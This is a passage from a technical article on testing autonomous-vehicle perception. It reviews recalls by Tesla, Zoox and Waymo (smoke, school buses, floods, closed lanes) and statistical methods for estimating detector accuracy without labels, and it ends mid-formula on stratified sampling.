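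These figures would let the agency estimate failure rates within each condition, provided the test examples resemble real driving. NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give crashes per mile with FSD engaged. It did not ask how many of those miles were driven in glare or fog, so the mileage data would not give crash rates for the conditions under investigation. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August.

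Some of the agency's questions have little to do with perception, such as why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. If the monitor detects the glare but the driver doesn't notice a silent yellow message, the resulting crash looks the same to an outside observer as one in which the monitor failed.

### Zoox: one car in heavy smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, operates driverless cars in which nobody can take over. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". By that account, perception failed, although "and respond"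 could also refer to a planning fault.

Zoox searched for similar events and found none, and it identified no injuries. The 105 cars had been running the affected software since 23 April. Calculating a failure rate from the one event would require knowing how often the cars encountered heavy smoke in that time. The expected number of events is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.6. Searching for similar events is hard because any smoke the software did not detect won't appear in its logs, so someone has to look for it in the raw recordings.

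The updated software reached all the cars on 15 July, 25 days after the event. Replaying the recording can show that the update detects that smoke, in that light and at that distance. Zoox would need 29 independent encounters with heavy smoke, without a miss, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the new version misses it less than 1 time in 10. It would have to stage or simulate nearly all of those encounters.

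Earlier that month, NHTSA's head Jonathan Morrison rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" in a letter to robotaxi companies, quoted in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. If he is right, robotaxis encounter these scenes often enough that a release test needs a separate failure rate for them.

### Waymo and the school buses

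Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already had software that made its cars stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, as every American state requires. It also had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles.

The two came into conflict after a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. A car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

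On this account, the recall concerned prediction and planning. The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so they had presumably detected it and read its signals correctly. A perception test could therefore have missed the fault, even with a perfect score on every frame.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October, after a media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped for the bus, then drove around its front, close to students who were getting off. Waymo's engineers identified the fault the same month. After validation that the company calls successful, it sent a correction to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and it filed the recall in December. Mauricio Peña, the company's safety chief, told KSAT he believed the cars were now better than human drivers around school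 buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025).

The violations continued on 1 December, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, the school district's police chief told FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). It was the company's 20th citation there since the school year began, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In its recall report, Waymo connects only 12 citations to the prediction fault, so at least eight have no published cause.

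In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for testing. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and another two or three violations followed. The district's transport director gave this account in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, which does not include the test results. Even a faultless result would have been weak evidence that the cars were reliable. If each car had approached a bus every five minutes, there would have been 96 approaches in total, and cars that wrongly pass 1 stopped bus in 200 would have had a 62 per cent chance of completing them all without a fault. A car park also has little of the surrounding traffic that could lead the software to a wrong prediction.

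The best-documented incident happened on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight on a dry road. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

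It is hard to say which part failed here. The car had identified a possible school bus, but even in easy conditions its software wasn't certain enough about the flashing lights and two extended stop arms to act alone. The person whose answer should have resolved the uncertainty was wrong, as annotators of test data sometimes are, and the planner acted on that answer. The board's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

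Five human drivers passed the same bus. Cameras on the district's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars accounted for 24 by the middle of January, about 0.7 per cent of the half-year figure. They did better than the average driver over that period only if they made up more than 0.7 per cent of the traffic that met stopped buses, and the district's figures don't include that share.

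On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* gives the query's number as RQ26006. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update had reached every car. Only 5 of the Austin district's 24 violations date from December or later, so the agency must be counting a different set of incidents, perhaps from later months or other cities.

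Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is evidence of improvement. The Austin district had been recording almost five violations a month. At that rate, the four and a half months of school between March and the query would have produced more than 20, and chance alone would almost never reduce that to zero. But the improvement could have come from perception, planning, better answers from remote staff, or a change in where and when the cars drive.

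### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) therefore describes a car that responds wrongly to something it has detected.

Waymo's interim remedy used maps and weather controls to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. In the weighted sum of failure rates, this reduces exposure to flooded roads but leaves the failure rate on them unchanged. A company can make such a change within hours, but it has to predict where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*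 (2026).

The first freeway recall concerned 13 cars that drove into construction zones that spring. Six, in Phoenix, did not recognise ramp-closure signs. The other seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on a single day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which does not specify how much of the fault lay in perception. The update changed how the software recognises construction zones and prioritises hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

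Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere that day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company filed another recall on 19 November, before it had a final remedy.

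A second recall filed on the same day followed a collision at an intersection. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), the car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer. If a test's labels come from the car's own sensors, a hidden officer has no label, so failing to detect the officer does not count as a miss. The car could pass on every such frame and still fail to act on a signal it had seen a moment earlier.

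### Why the incidents do not add up to a rate

All the recalled software was already making driverless trips, so each company had judged it ready for the road. It then failed in situations that are easy to describe, such as a stopped school bus or a closed lane. One verified incident proves that a gap exists, which a test set with no examples of the condition cannot do. The developer can then add the condition to the list its tests must cover, and start to measure how common it is and how often the model fails in it.

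Neither of those figures can be derived from the incidents alone. The number of reported failures depends on whether someone observed them. Austin has an unusually good count because its school buses have carried cameras since 2024. Encounters with smoke have no comparable camera record, and a car that misses a closed-lane sign on an empty freeway at night may never appear in a report. Even a complete count would have to be divided by the total number of encounters, including those in which the car behaved correctly, to get a failure rate.

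Incidents in a fleet are also correlated, because every car runs much the same software. The seven entries into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May are closer to a single failure, repeated by each car that reached the cones, than to seven independent trials. Counting them as seven would make the failure rate look higher and more precise than the evidence supports.

Finding the cause is difficult for similar reasons. Waymo's freeway remedy combined better recognition, new priorities, lower speeds, advance information about planned closures and more help from remote staff. Incidents continued, and an outsider cannot tell which change fell short, just as they could not have told which one was responsible if incidents had stopped. Waymo could find out by replaying the recordings with one change at a time, but recall reports do not contain such experiments.

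### Fewer crashes per mile

When reporters asked Waymo about the school buses, it cited the safety record of its whole fleet. It told CBS News in December 2025 that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites a 91 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes, and Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites a newer claim of 95 per cent. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but NPR notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

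Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, which is enough to take the injury figures seriously. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 77 reported injuries over that distance. A fleet at a fifth of that rate would cause about 15, a difference too large to be due to chance. The same mileage is too short to compare deaths, since human drivers would cause only about one.

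A fleet with such a record can still have a serious gap in a rare condition. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, one of them at a stopped school bus, and a fleet has 200 over the same distance, ten of them at stopped school buses. The fleet has a fifth as many injury crashes overall but ten times as many at school buses. Preventing all ten would barely change its overall crash rate, because they are only 5 per cent of its total.

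In the actual case, the gap had no effect on the average. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and crash statistics don't count illegal passes without a collision, so they omit the 24 violations in Austin. They do count collisions such as the one in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, which both federal agencies are investigating. Passing a stopped bus is dangerous because a child may run out, and a fleet can do it many times before that happens.

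The average also covers many versions of the software. The release with the prediction fault was in wide use for about nine weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles. Most of the mileage behind Waymo's crash figures at the time came from earlier releases without the fault. A good record over those miles is evidence about Waymo's engineering in general, but it can't show that a new release handles school buses as well as the old one did.

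The fleet statistics are still the best direct evidence on whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries overall. But the school district had asked whether the cars would stop for its buses, which a crash rate averaged over all driving doesn't show.

The difference matters more as a fleet grows. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If a car meets a certain condition once in 500,000 miles and handles it wrongly one time in ten, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's was in late 2025, would meet it four times a week and fail about once every two and a half weeks. With ten times the mileage, the fleet would fail four times a week at the same rate per mile.

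## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data

A fleet records far more frames than anyone can label. These frames show the streets, weather and times of day that the cars encounter, so researchers have developed methods to estimate a model's accuracy from them without labels. The methods need the model, labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They cost less than labelling, but each relies on an assumption about how the target data differ from the source data.

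### Reweighting the old labels

Importance weighting is a general form of the reweighting by exposure that survey researchers use. Each labelled source frame x counts with the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

which is how many times more common such frames are in the target data than in the source data.

Suppose a developer has labelled 1,000 source frames, 900 taken by day and 100 at night, with one pedestrian in each. The model misses 2 per cent of the pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at night. It will be deployed in a city where 40 per cent of the frames are taken at night.

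| | Source frames | Misses | Weight per frame | Weighted frames | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 18 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 | 600 | 12 |
| Night | 100 | 10 | 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) | | 1,000 | 52 (5.2%) |

The estimated miss rate rises from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent without a single new label. The price is a loss of precision, because 100 night frames now supply most of the estimate. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

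1,000² / (900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4²) = 500.

Even 500 is an overestimate here, because the formula assumes that misses vary equally in all frames, whereas most of the uncertainty comes from the night frames, where misses are more common. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, about what a random sample of 325 frames from the new city would give. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.6 per cent.

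Suppose the new city has few street lamps and the model misses 20 per cent of pedestrians there at night. The true miss rate is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 per cent, well outside the interval. The developer would still calculate 5.2 per cent, because the unlabelled frames show how often it is dark but not whether the model missed anyone. To find the error, the developer would need new labels for night frames from the city.

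To avoid choosing the conditions by hand, developers can train a classifier on equal numbers of source and target frames to tell which set a frame came from. If the classifier gives a frame a probability h of coming from the target data, the frame's weight is h / (1 − h). In the example, a night frame would have an h of 0.8 and so a weight of 4.

A finer description of the frames makes the method's assumption easier to accept. If the classifier can separate unlit streets from lit ones, the source frames from unlit streets get the extra weight. But there may be only five such frames, each with a weight of 50, and a single miss would then move the estimate by 5 percentage points. Analysts often cap the largest weights to make the estimate steadier, but this also moves it back towards the source figure.

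### Why no method works for every shift

The weights above are correct under covariate shift. Under label shift, where only the mix of classes changes, the correct weight is the ratio of class frequencies, p_target(y) / p_source(y). The same data can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which shift is assumed.

A toy classifier receives only an object's height, tall or low, and labels tall objects pedestrians and low objects bollards. Its source data contain 40 adults, 10 small children and 50 bollards, so it misclassifies the 10 children, an error rate of 10 per cent. In unlabelled recordings from a new city, 60 per cent of objects are tall, compared with 40 per cent in the source data.

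Under covariate shift, one low object in six is still a child, but low objects now make up only 40 per cent of all objects, so the error rate falls to 6.7 per cent. Under label shift, the city has more pedestrians, and four in five are still adults. The 60 tall objects in every 100 therefore imply 75 pedestrians, 15 of them children, and the error rate rises to 15 per cent. The recordings are equally consistent with both explanations.

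Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves. They also prove in general that a developer can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the developer's knowledge of the data and assumptions about the shift together leave a single possibility for p_target(y | x), the probability of each label given the input in the target data. This holds even if the developer knows the source data perfectly, including the labels, and knows exactly how often each input occurs in the target data.

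One half of the proof is that if p_target(y | x) is known, the classifier's accuracy can be calculated as the average, over all target inputs, of the probability of the label it predicts. For the other half, suppose two different versions of p_target(y | x) both fit everything the developer knows. For each input, a classifier could predict the label whose probability under the first version most exceeds its probability under the second. That classifier would be more accurate if the first version were true than if the second were. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method returns the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong in at least one case.

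Anyone who knew p_target(y | x) could also build the best possible classifier for the target data, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as solving the task. The proof covers methods that must work for any classifier, and a developer with one particular model may not need to know all of p_target(y | x). But the developer must still make some assumption about the shift that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

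*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes a less restrictive assumption than either covariate or label shift. The labels and a few input features can change together, but the distribution of the remaining features, given those labels and features, must stay the same. In the paper's example, more customers cancel a service in some states and fewer in others, while those who cancel in each state resemble those who cancelled there before.

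Chen and colleagues prove that the unlabelled data then determine the shift, provided the remaining features differ enough between classes. The guarantee no longer holds if more than half of the features can shift. On real datasets, their weighting method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66 per cent compared with standard approaches. The method suits tables of customer records better than camera images, where dusk or a new lens changes nearly every pixel. A developer could apply it to a short description of each frame, such as the weather, hour and type of road, but it would again miss streets that look harder in ways the description leaves out.

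### Counting the unsure answers

A classifier gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. If 90 per cent of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right, and the same held at every other level, the average confidence would equal the accuracy. But a network whose confidence matches its accuracy on source data is usually overconfident on unfamiliar data.

A simple alternative is to count an answer as correct if the model's confidence in it is above a fixed threshold. The threshold is hard to choose, as Deng and Zheng found in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020). With a threshold of 0.7, their accuracy estimates were off by about 1.5 percentage points on everyday photographs and 18 points on pictures of digits. With a threshold of 0.9, the errors were 7 and 26 points.

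Garg and colleagues use labelled source data to choose a confidence threshold. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), measures the model's error rate on that data, then finds the threshold t at which the share of source answers with confidence below t equals the error rate. ATC then estimates the error rate on the target data as the share of target answers with confidence below t.

Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of 1,000 labelled source images, and 60 of its answers on those images have a confidence below 0.72. If 1,500 of 10,000 unlabelled target images have a confidence below 0.72, the estimated error rate is 15 per cent. The method requires the number of answers below the threshold to match the number of errors, and to keep matching it when conditions change, but the low-confidence answers need not be the wrong ones.

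Garg and colleagues prove that average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy correctly in one artificial task, where the classifier relies partly on a misleading cue and the only thing that changes is how often that cue points to the right class. If the target data lack the clearest examples of each class, the guarantee fails and ATC overestimates accuracy. Thick fog could plausibly cause this by leaving only indistinct pedestrians in the data.

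### Measuring how far the data have moved

Deng and Zheng estimate accuracy from the distance between the source and target datasets. For each image, they record the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers called its features. They then summarise a whole dataset by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features, and measure the Fréchet distance between two datasets:

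d = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Converting distance into accuracy requires many datasets on which both are known. Each one is made from labelled images by pasting the objects onto a new background and applying three of six changes, such as rotation or a shift in brightness. The labels carry over, so the classifier's accuracy on each altered set can be measured. The method fits a straight line to 2,000 such sets for digits and 1,000 for photographs. Distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always goes with a lower accuracy.

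The line was less reliable on real datasets. Its prediction was close for photographs of house numbers, at 26.3 per cent accuracy against an actual 25.5. It was too low for handwritten digits from American post, at 50.1 per cent against 64.1, and for photographs from the Caltech collection, at 79.8 against 93.4. On the Caltech photographs, using the share of answers with a confidence above 0.7 as the estimate gave 93.3 per cent. A single distance between two datasets can include many differences that do not make the objects harder to recognise, as well as those that do.

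The fitted line must also hold for shifts that nobody simulated. Garg and colleagues tested this with another estimate, based on the fall in average confidence, which they corrected using a regression fitted to labelled examples of familiar shifts. When they introduced kinds of animal absent from training, the correction reduced the estimate's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, while ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any regression.

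### Comparing two models

Another method trains two models on the same data with different random settings and runs both on the unlabelled target data. The fraction of inputs on which they disagree is the estimated error rate. This doubles the computation needed for training, and the estimate is accurate only if the models share the right proportion of their errors.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image patch shows a pedestrian, two models that are each wrong with probability p, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ, will disagree with probability

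2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ).

If two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of patches and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18 per cent, so using disagreement to estimate the error rate gives nearly double the true figure. At a correlation of 0.71, which Gottschalk and colleagues measured between two similar networks, the models would disagree on only 5.2 per cent of patches, about half the true error rate. Disagreement misses errors that both models make, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian lying in the road. The estimate is exact when the models share exactly half their errors, which a developer cannot check without labels.

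### How far off the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. All figures were computed after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant fitted on source data. The version of importance weighting they tested groups inputs by the model's confidence.

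| Target data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement of two models | Thresholded confidence (ATC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected or redrawn versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new kinds within the same classes | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
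| Objects, new kinds within the same classes | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its error roughly tripled on kinds of animals absent from the training data. This is the worrying result for driving, because electric scooter riders were likewise a new kind of road user.

These estimation errors are also large compared with the miss rates a developer wants to establish. An error of 0.8 percentage points hardly matters when checking whether accuracy has fallen from 80 to 70 per cent, but it is too large to distinguish a miss rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent.

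### Objects that leave no score

All of this concerns classifiers, which return an answer and a confidence for every image. A detector returns a confidence only for the objects it reports. Suppose it finds three of the four lane markings in a frame, each with a confidence of 0.95. The average confidence is then 0.95, even though the detector found only 75 per cent of the markings. The missed marking has no confidence score, so it cannot lower the average or fall below a threshold.

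Frames in which a lane detector reports nothing are the hardest to interpret, because the car may be crossing a junction without markings or the detector may have missed every lane. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator that tries to tell these cases apart.

LanePerf estimates a lane detector's F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), from two inputs. The first is a summary of the whole scene, produced by a separate network pretrained on a large collection of images. The second is the average of the detector's internal features across the lanes it found, or a learned placeholder if it found none. A small network then predicts the F1 score from both inputs.

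Wu and colleagues tested it on OpenLane, a public dataset whose recordings are tagged by scene, weather and time of day. They trained CLRNet, a widely used lane detector, on the largest group of each type (residential areas, clear weather and daytime), fitted the estimators on held-out recordings from the same group, and applied the detector and estimators to the rest. CLRNet's true F1 score ranged from 0.63 in fog to 0.37 in car parks. The table gives the average error of the estimated F1 score, measured for each clip of about 200 frames.

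| Method | Average error | Rank correlation with the true score |
|---|---|---|
| LanePerf | 0.117 | 0.73 |
| Average confidence | 0.130 | 0.67 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.168 | 0.63 |
| Fall in average confidence | 0.176 | 0.67 |
| Thresholded confidence (ATC) | 0.183 | 0.64 |
| Energy score (from the raw outputs) | 0.213 | 0.56 |

ATC, the best method for classifiers, did worse here than average confidence, the simpler method it was meant to improve on. Wu and colleagues think that fitting a threshold or an offset to the source data ties the estimate too closely to source conditions. LanePerf's advantage over average confidence is small, and average confidence was better on highways and at night, where the scene network gets little information. Using the scene alone gave the worst results, so the estimate does depend on the detector's output.

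An average error of 0.117 is larger than most of the changes a developer would want to detect. In seven of the ten new conditions, CLRNet's true F1 score differed from its source score by less than that. Errors on single clips might cancel out over thousands of clips, but an average of absolute errors doesn't show whether they do. The estimates were least accurate in car parks, where the detector's performance had dropped the most.

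The detector can also reach the same F1 score with very different miss rates. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45, its F1 score is 0.6 and it misses more than half of the lanes. If the two values are swapped, the F1 score is still 0.6, but the detector misses a tenth of the lanes.

The placeholder does help with empty outputs. During one turn in a suburb, the labels contained no lanes and the detector correctly reported none. With no confidence scores to average, the average confidence method defaulted to an estimate of 0, while LanePerf used the image and came much closer to the true score. The default of 0 is correct, however, in the more dangerous case where there are lanes and the detector misses all of them.

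For detectors that draw boxes around objects, a developer can measure how stable the boxes are. The detector processes each frame twice, the second time with some of its internal features switched off, and a box that moves a lot or disappears counts as doubtful. Like confidence, this score does not reflect pedestrians that the detector misses in both runs.

### Missed cars that tracking and stereo can find

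Recordings from a car, unlike separate photographs, contain several views of the same object. If a detector finds a parked van in one frame but not in the next, it has probably missed the van in the second frame. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used such inconsistencies to find missed cars without labels.

The first check uses a tracker to follow every detected car into the next frames by matching image patches, without needing to recognise them as cars. If the tracker predicts a car where the detector has drawn no box, the car is a suspected miss. The second check uses two cameras mounted side by side. It calculates how far each part of the scene shifts between the two images, uses those shifts to move the boxes from the right image into the left one, and lists the boxes without a counterpart.

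Because trackers drift and detectors sometimes report cars that aren't there, many of the suspected cars are false alarms. A second classifier separates these from the real ones using 11 or 12 simple measurements, such as the suspected car's size, position and overlap with other boxes. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the detectors, the tracker and this classifier entirely on scenes from a video game, then tested them on real recordings from KITTI.

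With the strongest of three detectors, the tracking check reached an average precision of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for treating every suspected miss as real. The comparison score was already high because a good detector rarely reports a car that isn't there. With the weakest detector, the classifier raised the score from 0.65 to 0.87. The stereo check scored between 0.77 and 0.88.

These scores measure how well the classifier sorts the suspected misses, but they do not measure the share of all missed cars that the checks found. The overlap between the two checks gives a rough estimate of that share, much as ecologists use overlaps to estimate how many animals they failed to trap. With the strongest detector on KITTI, tracking flagged 1,335 misses and stereo flagged 1,509, including 493 that both flagged. If the two checks worked independently and every flag was right, the detector would have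 made about 1,335 × 1,509 / 493 ≈ 4,090 misses, and the checks together would have found 2,351 of them, or 58 per cent.

Neither condition holds. False flags inflate the total, and a car that the detector never finds cannot appear on either list, so the calculation omits it. Ramanagopal and colleagues name this as a limitation of their system. The tracker can follow a car only after the detector has found it once, and the stereo check needs a box in at least one of the two images.

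The checks are therefore worst at finding the more dangerous misses, in which a car stays undetected for many frames in a row. They work best when a car flickers in and out of detection, and the vehicle's own tracking software can often bridge those gaps. Ramanagopal and colleagues describe a car pulling out of a driveway that the detector misses for ten frames, by which time a collision may already have happened. A tracking check that starts from earlier detections would flag none of those ten frames.

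The checks are more useful for deciding which recordings to examine. Ramanagopal and colleagues mapped the flagged misses in recordings from Oxford and found that several junctions had about twice the rate of others that seemed similar. A developer could have the recordings from those junctions annotated first. The sorting step takes 5 milliseconds a frame, which is also fast enough to run inside the car.

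### Comparing one week of road tests with another

When a company replaces its driving software and the next week's test drives go better, the new version may be an improvement or the drives may have been easier. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt importance weighting to this problem in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*. Their study, from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, uses about 177,000 recorded segments of 10 to 15 seconds in which another vehicle cuts in.

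A neural network compresses each segment into 64 numbers, so that similar traffic situations lie close together. A classifier then predicts which week each segment came from. The method stops if the classifier does no better than chance, because there is nothing to correct, or if it is right more than about 60 per cent of the time, because the two weeks are too different to compare in this way.

The method looks for clusters of situations that were more common in one week than in the other. Each segment in such a cluster gets a weight equal to the ratio of the two frequencies, up to a limit, and all other segments keep a weight of 1. The clusters it found had recognisable causes, including temporary roadworks, more large vehicles cutting in, and a test route with more U-turns.

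Lu and colleagues used one week of driving to predict the share of segments with an uncomfortable driving event in each of two later weeks, with the same software throughout. A segment counted if a discomfort score, calculated from the movements of the car and its neighbours, exceeded a set limit. After reweighting, the predictions had relative errors of 0.96 and 0.50 per cent against the measured shares. If the measured share were 10 per cent, the larger error would be about 0.1 percentage points.

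This is an impressive result, but it is for ride comfort rather than miss rate. The researchers could check their prediction for the later weeks because the car's own software calculates the true discomfort score for every segment, whereas no such score exists for missed pedestrians.

The method's inputs would also be a problem for perception, because the 64 numbers summarise only the road users recorded in the car's logs. A segment with a missed cyclist on an otherwise empty road gets the same numbers as one with an empty road.

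The small errors were also measured under a small shift, as the classifier identified the right week only 53 per cent of the time. When Lu and colleagues compared two regions instead, it identified the right region 66.5 per cent of the time, which is above the method's limit. A developer trying to predict results in a new city would get a warning and no estimate.

The result also depends on using 64 numbers. With 128, the method found no clusters to correct, and with 10 it found scattered clusters that hardly matched. A developer who tried only 128 would have concluded that the weeks needed no adjustment.

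### Darker streets or a darker camera

The cases so far involve changes in the roads but not in the recording equipment. In a working fleet both can change at once, and unlabelled data may look the same whether the roads, the equipment or both have changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for models that use tabular data, such as one that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service.

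A drop in listening in the table may mean that subscribers are losing interest, or that a fault prevented the system from matching users to their listening records, so that active users appear with a count of zero. Importance weighting treats both as a change in the subscribers. Its estimate of the model's F1 score was off by 0.01 when listening had really fallen, but by 0.16 when the cause was a matching fault, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

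Optimal transport, which pairs each new record with a similar old one and uses the old record's label, had the opposite weakness. Its error was 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real change. When both occurred together, the error was 0.11 for importance weighting and 0.36 for optimal transport, but only 0.06 for assuming no change.

Leest and colleagues handle the data fault and the change in population separately. They first reproduce the fault in the old labelled data, for example by deleting the same field from the same share of records. They then reweight those records to match the new population, using only the fields the fault did not affect, and run the model on the result. On subscriber, taxi trip and loan data, and on a benchmark of twelve other tables, combining the two steps generally gave smaller estimation errors than using either alone.

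The same confusion can arise with a camera. In the importance-weighting example, the share of dark frames rises from 10 per cent in the source data to 40 per cent in the target data. More night driving would explain this, but so would a faulty exposure setting that darkens a third of the daytime frames. Reweighting gives an estimated miss rate of 5.2 per cent in both cases. With the fault, the true rate depends on how many pedestrians the model misses in the darkened daytime frames. If it misses 3 per cent of them, the overall miss rate is 3.1 per cent, and if it misses 30 per cent, the overall rate is 11.2 per cent.

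Following Leest and colleagues, the developer would darken a third of the labelled daytime frames in the same way and run the model on them again. That requires someone to have noticed the fault and to know what it does to an image. In the experiments, the researchers introduced the faults themselves, and the estimates got worse as they left more faults unidentified. Even when the faults were known, the combined estimate missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8 of a twelve-week simulation of the music service. By then, the share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled for reasons that the unlabelled records did not show.

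## Labelling a small sample and correcting automatic labels

Labelling a random sample of a few hundred of the music service's current subscribers would have revealed the rise in departures that the unlabelled records did not show. Similarly, if annotators label a random sample of frames from a city with unlit streets, the developer can estimate the miss rate there without assuming anything about how that city differs from the old one.

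*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the number of labels needed for a true rate θ and a target standard error τ:

B = θ × (1 − θ) / τ²

If a detector misses 4 per cent of pedestrians, a test on 1,000 independent pedestrians estimates that miss rate with a standard error of 0.62 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes 4,000 pedestrians. A developer who can label only 1,000 can still get a more precise estimate by choosing the frames more carefully, or by having a model label everything and using people to correct its errors.

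### Dividing the labels between easy and hard frames

Suppose a developer has 100,000 unlabelled frames from the new city, each showing one pedestrian. The developer classes 10,000 of them as hard because of low confidence, bad weather or a failed tracking check. The developer doesn't yet know that the detector misses 31 per cent of the pedestrians in the hard frames and 1 per cent in the easy ones. That makes 3,100 + 900 = 4,000 misses, or 4 per cent of all pedestrians.

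In stratified sampling, the developer decides in advance how many labels each group will get, then weights the measured miss rates by each group's share of the frames. If group h contains a share W of the frames, has a miss rate p and receives n labels, then

variance of the estimate = Σ W² × p × (1 − p) / n,

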